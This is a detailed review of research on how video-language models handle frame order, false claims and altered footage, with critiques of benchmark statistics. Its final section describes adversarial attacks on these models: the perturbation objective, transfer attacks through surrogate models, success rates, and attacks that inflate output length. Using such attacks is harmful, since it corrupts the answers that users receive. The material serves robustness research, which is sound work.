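| Test | Models | Guessing | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion | 8 | 16.7% | 98% | 24.3% | 13.7% to 21.3% |
| Fragments, temporal questions | 5 | about 17% | 92% | 8% | 3% to 19% |
| Rejecting a false claim | 11 | 50% | 89.6% | 78.9% | 25.5% to 48.1% |
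| Recipe, steps rearranged | 6 | 25% | 94.9% | 69.1% | 13.6% to 24.5% |
| Recipe, blank video | 6 | 25% | 100% | 9.3% | 14.2% to 56.8% |
| Spatial anomalies | 12 | – | 93% | 91.3% | 10.4% to 92.5% |
| Temporal anomalies | 12 | – | 97% | 30.6% | 1.7% to 15.7% |

People found temporal anomalies slightly easier to detect than spatial ones, but every model did much worse on them. Part of the gap may exist because edited footage is full of cuts, so a cut is weaker evidence of an anomaly than a sudden green tint. The researchers also report no false-alarm rate, so we don't know how often the models would report a problem in unaltered videos.

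In a related task, the researchers cut one action out of a video and asked for a one-sentence description of what was visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided describing anything not shown in 38% of 100 videos, compared with 78% for people. It scored 70% when it only had to choose the right sequence from four options.

### Which scores show a bias

Four of the eight models scored below chance (16.7%) on camera motion, but their scores are too close to chance to support Sethuraman and colleagues' interpretation that the models are biased towards wrong answers. The published counts imply 300 clips per model, so the standard error for guessing is √(0.167 × 0.833 / 300), or about 2.2 percentage points. Six of the eight models scored within two standard errors of chance (12.4% to 21.0%). Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and, narrowly, Qwen3-VL-235B scored above that range.

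The scores do show that most of these models can't name a basic camera motion. The result held in more than 200 further videos in which the researchers varied length, frame rate, speed and scene. Results were similar on real driving footage, where models had to say whether the car changed lanes. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a lane change in 24 of the 118 clips that contained one and, going by its published accuracy, in 11 of the 82 that didn't.

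The false-claim scores have a different weakness: every statement in the test is false, so DISAGREE is always the right answer. Without using the video, a model could score 100% by always disagreeing or 0% by always agreeing. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a matched set of true statements. A low score could therefore come from deference to the user, a general tendency to say yes, or an inability to tell true statements from false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 78.9% is also uncertain, because the model might reject many true statements too.

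The results by claim type suggest that many answers didn't depend on the video. People rejected 80% of claims that substituted a similar action and 97% of claims that reversed a process, such as pouring milk out of a bowl instead of into it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rejected between 36.1% and 40.2% of the claims of each type. If it had been checking them against the video, some types should have been easier than others.

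On the recipe test, 56% to 70% of the models' errors matched the usual order of the recipe. Errors made at random would match it about a third of the time, because each question had three wrong options. This is good evidence that the models use the usual order as a shortcut. The blank-video scores are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because Gemini 2.5 Pro evidently compares the picture with the question when the video shows something. It correctly answered "cannot determine" for 9.3% of ten-second black clips and 1.0% of 45-second ones, but it scored 72.4% on unrelated footage, where the same answer was correct.

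### Fragments and the mosaic control

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on temporal NExT-QA questions fell from 74% on the original videos to 8% on the fragmented ones, while people went from 95% to 92%. These questions had an extra option, "Cannot determine from the video", which counted as wrong. Without that option, Gemini fell from 80% to 40%, still about twice the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. Much of the drop to 8% therefore comes from Gemini declining to answer, and it could still use some of the evidence in the fragmented videos.

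The open models scored too low for guessing to explain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 6% on the fragmented videos even when it had to pick one of the five original answers, where guessing would get 20%. The researchers take this as a sign of how severe the failure is, but a model that had lost all visual information should still score about 20%. Something else must have lowered the score, perhaps replies that named no option.

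The open models also received much less of the fragmented video than people did. They take 64 frames from a typical NExT-QA clip, or about one every 0.6 seconds. Each frame shows 19% of the picture at a different moment, so the model never receives the whole picture from any moment. Sethuraman and colleagues treat this as a confound, but they point out that Gemini received 24 frames per second and its performance still collapsed.

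To separate an inability to combine frames from a difficulty with strange-looking input, they ran a control called the Sequential Mosaic. It works as follows:

1. They take a still image that makes sense only as a whole. Either it contains several objects in different places, such as a cat in one corner and a dog in another, or a word runs through the centre so that its letters are cut apart.
2. They divide it into four quadrants.
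3. In the temporal condition, the model receives a four-frame video in which each frame shows one quadrant.
4. In the spatial condition, it receives the same four quadrants together in a two-by-two grid.
5. The question is the same in both conditions, for example which two animals are present.

| | One quadrant per frame | All four in one grid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6% | 54% |
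| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 48% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 2% | 49% |
| People | 84% | 96% |

The researchers argue that unfamiliar input would hurt a model in both conditions, so the gap must come from integrating evidence over time. The control shows that the models can read the content when it arrives in one piece, and with only four frames, sparse sampling is an unlikely cause. But the grid puts the quadrants back into an ordinary picture, while a video that flashes one quarter of a scene after another is unlike normal footage, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out unfamiliar input as the cause.

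The published scores also combine the two types of image, which test different abilities. Reading a word whose letters are cut in half requires a model to join parts of shapes from different frames, while naming two animals only requires recognising each one and retaining the first. Separate scores would show whether the models fail at joining shapes or at retaining information from earlier frames.

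### The vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B

A plausible cause of the trouble with shapes is the way Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model Sethuraman and colleagues examined most closely, merges video frames. Its vision encoder combines neighbouring frames in pairs and applies almost the same filter to both (the filters have a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means they point in the same direction). In effect, the encoder averages the two frames, and an average is the same whichever frame came first.

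After that, no information passes between groups. For a test input of four frames, the encoder produced 2,048 tokens and divided them into 32 windows of 64 tokens. In most layers, each token could therefore draw on only 3.1% of the input. Four of the encoder's 32 layers are meant to attend more widely, but the researchers measured no attention between groups in these layers either.

They confirmed the effect with a drawing of points connected by lines, showing the left half in one group of frames and the right half in another. The model found the connections within a group but missed the one that crossed between groups, even when the line was 10 pixels wide. It still counted the objects correctly and answered questions about their positions. Each result comes from five runs, but the researchers turned off randomness in the model's output, so the five runs count as only one.

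This isolation doesn't explain failures on event order in general. The researchers found that the language model attends to the tokens of every group, so it can compare a cup on the table in one group with a cup in someone's hand in the next. The encoder's design prevents it from joining a line or a letter across frames, but answering most questions about order doesn't require that.

### Playback direction and camera motion

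The researchers also trained linear probes at six stages of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained one set to distinguish forward videos from reversed ones, using 1,300 pairs of clips showing directional processes such as melting or pouring. They trained the other to distinguish between zooming in, zooming out, panning left and panning right, using 1,600 synthetic clips.

| Stage | Playback direction (guessing: 50%) | Camera motion (guessing: 25%) |
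|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1% | 39.3% |
| Projector | 71.3% | 37.8% |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2% | 36.1% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9% | 37.4% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4% | 32.8% |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0% | 34.2% |

Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that models encode playback direction but then override it, and that they never encode camera motion. They use this contrast to explain why models describe reversed videos as if they were playing forwards. The figures support a weaker version of both claims.

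For the encoder and the projector, the probe received the features of all the time slots side by side, in their true order. If a clip shows a burning candle, the probe can learn that a tall candle in the first slot and a short one in the last means forward playback. The encoder only has to represent each moment as a still picture. The 73.1% result therefore shows that the ordered pictures contain the direction of playback, but not that the encoder computed anything about time, which is unlikely because it has no attention between groups.

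The probes in the language model are more informative because they used a single token, the last visual one, which can reflect the order only if the model has gathered information from earlier frames into it. Accuracy of 66% to 68% in the early layers means the model had combined the frames to some extent. The researchers warn that scores from the encoder and the language model aren't directly comparable, so the meaningful drop is from 67.9% at layer 9 to 51.4% at layer 18, not the 20 points between the encoder and the last layers.

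An override is only one possible cause of that drop. By layer 18 the model may have moved the information from the visual tokens to the question tokens, which this probe didn't cover. The model may also have discarded the information because the prompt required only a description of the video. Probing the final token, with a prompt about direction, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

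The camera-motion scores are low but above chance. The test set had 320 clips, so the standard error of guessing is about 2.4 points, and even the lowest score, 32.8%, is more than three standard errors above the chance level of 25%. A weak camera-motion signal is therefore present throughout. In the last layers, camera motion is slightly easier to read than playback direction.

The method may also underestimate the information in the encoder's features. Before training the encoder's probe, the researchers averaged the features over the whole picture at each time slot. This removes most of the information about where things are, which is mainly what a pan changes. A zoom changes how large things look, and that information should survive averaging better, so the averaging can't explain the whole result. The researchers also trained the probes without any safeguard against overfitting, on 1,280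 clips with at least 1,280 input numbers per time slot.

### Blocking the flow of information

Linear probes don't show whether a model uses the information they find, but attention knockouts address that question. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (Gou, Ma and colleagues, 2025; later at CVPR 2026) applied knockouts to four open models with 7 billion parameters each. It separately blocked attention from text tokens to video tokens, between frames, and between patches in the same frame.

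Blocking the route from video to text in every layer lowered scores by far the most, although the models kept between 48% and 70% of their original scores without any access to the video. Blocking attention between frames in every layer had very little effect, as did blocking it within frames. Gou and colleagues infer that the models understand a video mainly by using the question to look things up in it, and hardly at all by relating frames to one another.

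Accuracy barely changed when they blocked the route from video to text only after the first 60% of the layers. The largest gain came from the layers between 50% and 60% of the way through. Based on this, they saved computation by removing all video tokens after layer 18 and allowing only attention within frames in the first eight layers. This reduced the attention computation to 37.1% of the original, while LLaVA-Video's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 60.8% on MVBench and from 62.4% to 60.0% on VideoMME.

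But the shuffling and reversal tests showed that few questions in the study's three datasets (VideoMME, MVBench and EgoSchema) need frame order, so blocking the attention that could carry that information will barely lower accuracy in any model.

Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, ran a similar experiment on questions that do need order. They trained LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter image model, further on videos and tested it on five tasks from TVBench. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, then stopped each frame from drawing on earlier frames in the first half of the layers. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, and would fall to 50% with two options or 25% with four if the model were only guessing.

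| Task | Options | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall expected from guessing | Share of that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling an action from its opposite | 2 | 24.1 | 50 | 48% |
| Which action came first | 2 | 20.2 | 50 | 40% |
| Direction of a scene change | 2 | 18.0 | 50 | 36% |
| Direction of a moving object | 4 | 44.8 | 75 | 60% |
| Number of objects moving at a given time | 4 | 60.8 | 75 | 81% |

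With the attention blocked, the model sometimes gave the opposite of the right answer, saying that a person standing up was sitting down or that a sphere moving right was moving left. Blocking the same attention in the original image model had little effect on most tasks, so the video model apparently learned to relate frames during video training. The measured drops are probably somewhat too large, because some of the selected answers were lucky guesses that almost any disturbance could change.

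The two studies are therefore compatible. Models can relate frames to one another, and they rely on this ability when a question requires it. Part of the remaining difference between the studies may come from their methods. Kim and colleagues blocked windows of nine layers because information got around the block when it covered only a few neighbouring layers, whereas Gou and colleagues used windows of four in their layer-by-layer tests.

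Two other studies describe a similar sequence of steps. In *Causality Matters* (2025), blocking attention between frames did the most harm near layer 10, while blocking attention from the question to the video did harm in the middle layers. Blocking attention between frames lowered the probability of the answer by 4% to 6%, a much smaller effect than in *Map the Flow*. *CircuitProbe* (2025) traces objects instead of order and finds that early and middle layers gather the general context, while later ones bring in detail about specific objects. It places some use of visual detail in later layers than Gou and colleagues do.

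Kim and colleagues found that information from the video reaches the question's tokens in the early and middle layers, then passes from them to the final token in the middle and late layers. This order matters for interpreting REVEAL's probes, because layer 18 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 28 layers is 64% of the way through, past the depth where the four models in the knockout study stopped needing the video tokens. A probe on a visual token at that depth may find nothing because the model no longer uses the video tokens.

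The same timing casts doubt on REVEAL's explanation of the false-claim results. Sethuraman and colleagues measured the share of the final token's attention that goes to the video. When the prompt contained a false claim, this share fell by an average of about 5 percentage points in models trained to follow instructions and 2 points in the version without that training. The drop was largest in the last layers, reaching about 15 points by layer 27. But if the Qwen models resemble those in the knockout study, attention to the video in the last layers has little influence on the answer. The prompts also differed in wording and content, and those differences alone can shift attention. The researchers call their evidence correlational and say a knockout test is still needed.

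They make the stronger claim that the wording of the recipe questions can leave the video with no causal role. To test this, they compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's predictions for the first word of its reply when given a real video and when given random noise. The KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, was 1.98 for an open question about what was happening and 0.10 for a question that listed the steps of a recipe in their usual order.

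However, a description can begin with many words, while a multiple-choice reply usually begins with one of four letters. The second pair of distributions therefore has less room to differ, regardless of how the model processes the video. The researchers also seem to have used only one real video. A fair comparison would pair the recipe question with a multiple-choice question containing no hint of the usual order.

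### Changes of speed in newer models

*ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that a model can contain temporal information it doesn't use. The researchers tested three recent open models, before any extra training, on 164 clips from the TOMATO benchmark in which something speeds up or slows down. They used linear probes at many depths of the language model to distinguish the two cases, from either the video tokens or the final token, which the model uses to produce its answer. They also compared the probabilities the model gave to the two options to see which it would choose.

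In Qwen3.5-9B, a probe on the video tokens in the middle layers was right 84% of the time, and a probe on the final token was right 83% of the time as early as layer 4. By the last layer, the final-token probe was right 60% of the time, and the model's own answers were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. The information reached the final token, where the model forms its answer, but had mostly faded by the last layer. The loss in REVEAL could be explained by information moving elsewhere, but this one can't, because the researchers probed the final token itself.

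Qwen3-VL-8B lost the information at a different point. Probes detected the speed change in its video tokens (80%) but reached at most 62% on its final token, so little of the information got to the answer position. In Molmo2-8B, probes found little of it in either the video tokens (at most 61%) or the final token (at most 66%). Temporal information can weaken on the way to the output, remain in the video tokens, or never appear in a form the probes can detect.

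Luan and colleagues used some safeguards that REVEAL's probes lack. They compressed the activations to 32 numbers before training each probe and kept clips from the same source video together when splitting the data into training and test sets. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 52% to 53%, and the question's text alone gave 53.6%, so the higher scores must come from the video. With only 164 clips, the margin of error is about 7 points. Molmo2's 61% and 66% are therefore hard to interpret, but the gap between 84% and 52% is well outside that margin.

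Molmo2 also shows that information can be present even when a probe can't decode it. The model encodes each frame separately, and a linear probe on the encoder's output was right about the speed change only 53% of the time. But after Luan and colleagues trained the language model further, leaving the encoder unchanged, the speed change was easy to decode from Molmo2's activations. The encoder's output must therefore have contained the necessary information in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. The same could be true of camera motion in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

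Luan and colleagues summarise one earlier study in which the direction of motion could be read from inside the models but their answers didn't reflect it, and another with the same result for the number of repetitions. A study of driving videos recovered cues about the car's own motion with probes and light further training, which conflicts with the view in REVEAL that camera motion is lost before the language model begins. Another study located the bottleneck for the direction of time at the projector, where the probe in REVEAL lost less than two points. These studies used different models and tasks, so information may not be lost in the same place in every model.

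A successful probe doesn't show which part of the activations a model relies on, either. When Luan and colleagues removed between 1 and 16 of the directions that the probes used to read the speed change, the choices between the two options shifted by at most 1.2 points, compared with 0.6 points for random directions. The model may store the information in several places, so removing one copy has little effect, or the probes may be reading a trace that doesn't affect the answer.

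## How do models respond when a video is deliberately altered?

When someone rearranges the events in a video so that a different answer becomes correct, most models still give the usual answer. Models also make more mistakes when an algorithm changes the pixels by amounts a viewer would barely notice, though how many more depends on what the attacker knows about the model. Other tests count stable answers as robustness without checking whether the model used the video, but a model that doesn't use the video would give the same answer after any change to it.

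The video tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of failure than to the scores of current systems.

### Rearranged events and misleading lists

Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency*, built a benchmark called TemRobBench to test what models do when the order of events in a video conflicts with common sense or with the prompt. They took 562 videos from COIN, a dataset of instructional videos in which annotators had already marked each event. The videos average 107 seconds and about six events. Software turned the annotations into 1,686 multiple-choice questions, using two kinds of edit:

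- **Rearranged video.** The researchers cut the video into its events and changed their order, so that someone arranges the separated wires before stripping the insulation, for example. The model has to pick the order in which the events appear. One option gives the edited order, which is correct, one gives the original order, and the other two give neither.
- **Misleading list.** The video stays intact, but the prompt includes a list of its events in the wrong order. The model has to say in which order two of them happen. One option matches the video, one matches the list, and two match neither.

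The shortcut is the option that matches common sense or the list. For comparison, each model also answered the questions with the original video and a correct list. The table gives accuracy before and after each edit, and the share of originally correct answers that changed to the shortcut. Liang and colleagues call this share the flip rate, although it leaves out answers that changed in other ways.

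| Model | Video: before | After | Turned to shortcut | List: before | After | Turned to shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILA1.5-7B | 24.0% | 20.8% | 70.2% | 66.8% | 13.8% | 56.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48.0% | 29.2% | 72.2% | 81.8% | 21.2% | 60.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 55.5% | 26.4% | 75.0% | 86.9% | 33.1% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 54.9% | 24.6% | 83.7% | 76.6% | 38.8% | 33.0% |
| InternVL-2.5-13B | 60.7% | 24.7% | 85.5% | 82.7% | 52.4% | 32.2% |
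| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 16.8% | 82.3% | 83.6% | 57.9% | 19.0% |

On the rearranged videos, these models scored between 16.8% and 29.2%, where guessing among four options gives 25%, but the better ones weren't guessing. GPT-4o gave the original order on at least 55% of the rearranged videos (82.3% of the 67.1% it had answered correctly in their original form) and the order shown on 16.8%. This makes the scores on the original videos hard to interpret. Common sense and the video give the same answer there, so GPT-4o's 67.1% could come largely from knowing how such tasks usually go.

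Sparse sampling probably doesn't explain this, since all of these models except VILA1.5 received 32 frames, or about five per event if the events fill the video. When the researchers swapped a single pair of neighbouring events, nearly all the originally correct answers changed to the shortcut, whereas more thorough shuffling produced fewer shortcut answers. Liang and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, with the model mistaking a nearly normal video for a normal one. The task may also simply be harder after a single swap, because the correct option and the shortcut then differ only in that pair, and a model has to order those two events correctly to tell them apart.

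The misleading list did less harm to the stronger models. Liang and colleagues suggest that language models are better at spotting misleading text than misleading video, but the two tests aren't equivalent, because one asks for a whole sequence and the other for the order of two events. The list in the comparison condition was correct, so a model could copy the answer from it. mPLUG-Owl3's fall from 86.9% to 33.1% therefore combines the effects of losing a correct hint and receiving a false one, and a run with no list would separate them.

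To check whether the remaining correct answers were reliable, the researchers asked each question four times with the correct option in a different position, and counted it only if the model was right at least three times. On the rearranged videos, this reduced VILA1.5-7B's score from 20.8% to 1.2% and that of another open model, LLaVA-Hound, from 26.5% to 0.7%. A preference for one answer position fits these results better than the researchers' conclusion that such models had been guessing. Random guessing would score about 5% on the stricter measure (the chance of at least three hits in four tries at 25% each is 13/256), while a model that always chose the same letter would score 0% on it and 25% on ordinary accuracy. GPT-4o's score hardly changed (16.8% to 16.7%), which means that it gave the same answers wherever the options stood.

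### Training against the shortcuts

The remedy that Liang and colleagues propose, PanoDPO, extends a standard training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In ordinary DPO, each training example has a preferred answer and a rejected one. Let r(y; x, v) be how much training has raised the log-probability of answer y, given question x and video v, compared with a frozen copy of the model. For a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, the training loss is

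−log σ(β[r(y; x, v) − r(y′; x, v)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer.

PanoDPO adds two terms of the same form that hold the answer fixed and vary the input. The video term compares the intact video v with a damaged version v′:

−log σ(β[r(y; x, v) − r(y; x, v′)]).

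It rewards the model for finding the correct answer more probable with the intact video than with the damaged one, which a model that ignores the video can't do. The text term compares the question with and without a misleading passage c, written by GPT-4o:

−log σ(β[r(y; x + c, v) − r(y; x, v)]).

This rewards the model for holding on to the correct answer despite the passage. (The paper's prose calls the misleading version the rejected one, which would reverse the sign, but the printed formula is the one that fits the aim.)

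The table shows the results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, using the stricter accuracy measure.

| Training or prompt | Rearranged video: strict accuracy | Turned to shortcut | Misleading list: strict accuracy | Turned to shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.8% | 72.2% | 11.7% | 60.3% |
| Told not to rely on prior knowledge or text | 8.9% | 71.8% | 11.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 9.6% | 69.4% | 12.2% | 58.8% |
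| PanoDPO | 16.6% | 55.5% | 15.3% | 50.3% |

Instructions made almost no difference, and ordinary DPO made little. PanoDPO nearly doubled strict accuracy on rearranged videos, but more than half of the originally correct answers still changed to the shortcut answer. Each added term helped mainly with its own kind of edit. Removing the video term lowered strict accuracy on rearranged videos to 12.4%, and removing the text term lowered strict accuracy with a misleading list to 12.9%. Shuffling frames was a better way to damage the training videos (16.6%) than blanking some frames (14.3%) or cropping them (13.7%).

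Accuracy on three general benchmarks also rose by about 3 points, so the training did not reduce ordinary performance. The rise is only weak evidence that the model uses frame order better, because most questions in such benchmarks can be answered without it. The method also trains the model to give an answer a lower probability when the frames are out of order, even if order doesn't affect the answer, as with a question about the colour of a shirt. The benchmark averages could hide this weakness.

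### Noise, distractions and typing errors

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of alterations in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*. Their benchmark, Trust-VideoLLMs, has 6,955 videos and 30 tasks, eight of which concern robustness. The others cover truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy. They ran 5 commercial and 18 open models, giving each at most 64 frames. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first overall, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

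One noise test added random speckle to frames from 200 MVBench videos, which should not change any answer as long as the picture stays legible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 64.4% to 22.5%, GPT-4o's from 67.5% to 41.3%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 44.5% to 30.4%. Some weaker open models hardly changed. Oryx1.5-7B lost 1 point and ShareGPT4Video-8B gained 2.5.

Another task tested whether an irrelevant video can distract a model. The model had to judge whether a written sentence was positive or negative while also receiving a video whose mood matched the sentence, contradicted it or was neutral.

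| Model | Matching video | Contradicting video | Neutral video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 77% | 56% | 68% |
| LiveCC-7B | 84% | 50% | 83% |

LiveCC-7B did well on the task from the text alone, but no better than chance when given a contradicting video. Wang and colleagues point out that efforts to make models pay more attention to video may have this side effect. In TemRobBench, by contrast, models gave too little weight to the video. Together, the results suggest that smaller models have trouble judging when the video is relevant, and that making them rely more or less on video in general wouldn't fix this.

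Results on the remaining tasks with legible input are mixed. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the best captions for 250 aerial videos of events such as floods and fires, but this task tests how models handle unfamiliar footage, not altered footage. Resistance to misleading prompts ranged from 70.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet to zero for some open models, a spread at least as wide as in REVEAL's test of false claims. Spelling mistakes, grammatical errors and stray symbols in the question had no consistent effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 3.5 points on average, while Claude 4 Sonnet gained 7.4. Almost all the percentages for the largest open models in that task are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that those models answered only about 35 questions. If so, one answer moves the score by nearly 3 points.

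### What a shuffled video should do to an answer

Wang and colleagues also dropped or shuffled frames of 200 MVBench videos at random, with a probability of 0.2, and scored each model by how much accuracy it lost. In their ranking, a smaller loss means better "temporal understanding robustness". Most other researchers, including Xiao and colleagues, treat a small loss as a fault.

Both interpretations can be right, depending on the question and on the edit.

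| Edit | Question | What a model that reads the video should do |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the frames | Does not depend on order | Keep its answer |
| Shuffle all the frames | Depends on order | Lose accuracy, or say that it can't tell |
| Put the events in a new, definite order | Depends on order | Give the new answer |
| Drop or misplace a few frames | Either kind | Keep its answer if the remaining frames still show it |

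Trust-VideoLLMs simulates accidental damage, such as that caused by a faulty recording or a bad connection. If a few frames are out of place, the user still wants to know what happened in the video, and a person could usually work it out. A stable answer is therefore desirable, provided that the model was using the frames in the first place.

The Trust-VideoLLMs score gives the same credit to a model that repairs the frame order and a model that never used it. This is a bigger problem on MVBench, where few questions seem to need frame order. On questions that do need it, the score would penalise models for using it. For example, Qwen3-VL lost 37 points to shuffling on TempCompass questions about change. That would count as a severe failure under this score, but it is among the clearest signs that the model uses frame order at all.

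In the benchmark's results, models that did better on truthfulness tasks tended to do worse on temporal robustness. Wang and colleagues suggest that performance dropped more for the Claude models because they rely more on precise temporal understanding, which would make the larger drop a side effect of a strength.

The ranking is too uncertain to support either view. Score changes across the 23 models ranged from a gain of 3.8 points to a loss of 4.2. With 200 questions, if only a tenth of the answers switch between right and wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points, which is larger than any of these changes. The paper's text also contradicts its table of scores. The text describes Oryx-34B as struggling and the Claude models as poor, but the table ranks Oryx-34B first, Claude 4 Sonnet seventh and Claude 3.7 Sonnet thirteenth. The text reports no loss for the Gemini models, but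 in the table Gemini 1.5 Pro gains 2.8 points and Flash loses 0.6.

A fair test would first separate the questions that depend on frame order from those that don't, then measure accuracy with the frames in order, after light damage, and after a full shuffle. On the questions that depend on order, a robust model would do well with ordered or lightly damaged frames and badly with shuffled ones. A model that scores the same in all three conditions has either used a shortcut or inferred the order from the content of the frames, as with the half-eaten cake.

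### Changes too small to notice

Optimised perturbations leave the events and their order intact. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe them as the changes that do the most harm to a model's answer within a fixed budget, which keeps them hard to see. For a model M, a video v, a question q and a correct answer a, the usual formulation is

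δ* = argmax L(M(v + δ, q), a), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, and δ is the change to the video. The limit ε is often 16/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so this limit lets each value change by at most 16, or about 6% of the range.

Using the formula requires calculating how each pixel affects the loss, which takes full access to the model's internal parameters. Users of a commercial service don't have that access, but an attacker can compute the change on another model, called a surrogate, and rely on it to work on the target too. This is called a transfer attack. Full-access attacks measure the worst case, while transfer attacks measure what an outsider could do.

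*FMM-Attack* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reported the first attack of this kind designed for video-language models. It assumed full access to the target, limited the change to 16, and could work by altering fewer than 20% of the frames. When shown the altered videos, Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat gave wrong answers or nonsense, such as a long run of repeated digits. Random noise had much less effect. On Video-ChatGPT, random changes averaging 8 steps lowered accuracy from 50% to 45% with GPT-3.5 as judge and left it at 33% with GPT-4 as judge. The 17-point gap between the two judges' scores for the same answers to the unaltered videos was larger than the effect of the noise.

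FMM-Attack is now of historical interest, partly because it transferred poorly. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a version that alters every frame the surrogate receives, and with the paper's own method, which uses the image model BLIP-2 as its surrogate. The table gives each attack's success rate on MSVD-QA, the dataset of ten-second clips, with GPT-4o-mini judging whether the answers were still correct. The first two attacks used Video-LLaMA as their surrogate, so they had full access to that model.

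| Attack | Chat-UniVi | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | VideoChat | Video-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMM-Attack | 8.7% | 18.8% | 13.8% | 27.9% (full access) |
| All of the surrogate's frames | 11.6% | 25.3% | 15.1% | 64.1% (full access) |
| Computed on BLIP-2 | 48.4% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 74.9% |

The attack computed on BLIP-2 averaged 58.0% on MSVD-QA and 58.3% on MSRVTT-QA, again within a fixed pixel limit. Huang and colleagues attribute FMM-Attack's weak transfer partly to frame sampling. If an attack alters only some frames and the target model samples others, the model receives a mostly clean video. They also think that the changes overfit to the features of one video model and that attacks on lower-level image features transfer better.

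The transfer attack did better on Video-LLaMA than either attack with full access to the model. Someone with full access could always make the same change to the video, so the full-access attacks in the comparison were far from the worst case. The transfer attack also worked best on VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, which both contain a Q-Former, the component BLIP-2 uses to connect its vision encoder to its language model. Shared components may explain much of the transfer, and if so, a model with a different design would be less vulnerable to the attack.

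These results are weak evidence about temporal grounding, because the surrogate in the strongest attack processes still images and most MSVD-QA questions are about which people and objects are in the clip. The attack succeeds by disrupting recognition of single frames.

### Losses on later models

In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer on later models and a harder benchmark. They trained a network to alter videos, with changes limited to 16/255, using a surrogate with only 1 billion parameters (InternVL-2.5-1B). They then tested the altered videos on seven other models. The benchmark, MMBench-Video, has clips of 30 seconds to 6 minutes, and a language model grades each answer on a scale rather than as right or wrong.

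| Model | Original videos | Altered videos | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.45 | 1.25 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.39 | 13% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.61 | 1.42 | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.88 | 1.70 | 10% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1.58 | 1.45 | 8% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.59 | 8% |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.50 | 6% |

On average, the models lost about 10% of their score. The paper's headline figure of 22.8% is how much more damage the method did than the best competing attack. For GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, the method lowered the score by 0.18, compared with 0.17 for the closest competing attack.

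Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini lost as much in absolute terms as the open models. Zhang and colleagues describe these two commercial models as more robust because the new attack beat rival attacks by a smaller margin on them than on the open models. The results for the commercial models are less certain. In two categories of question, their average scores move only in steps of 0.25 and 0.1, which suggests averages over as few as 4 and 10 answers. An older attack that lowered the open models' scores by 0.02 points or less appeared to lower Gemini's by 0.11 and GPT-4.1 Mini's by 0.08, and some of that may be noise.

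The paper's worked example suggests that the losses are modest because models can answer some questions without relying on the video. After the change to the pixels, a model mistook a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat, and on two other questions it described the scene correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. It still answered a question about non-Newtonian fluids correctly, because it could do so from general knowledge.

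Altered videos can slow models down as well as cause wrong answers. In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), who had full access to the models, used altered videos to make outputs more than 205 times longer and response times more than 15 times longer.

### Small losses from low scores

Trust-VideoLLMs also includes optimised perturbations, limited to 16/255 and generated with an algorithm developed for transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues perturbed selected frames of 100 MVBench videos, then tested separately how well the models classified and described the content. Most models lost some classification accuracy, but few lost much.

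| Model | Original videos | Altered videos | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT-7B | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52% | 54% | none (gained 2 points) |
| LongVA-7B | 37% | 34% | 8% |
| TPO-7B | 31% | 28% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 50% | 9% |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 41% | 33% | 20% |

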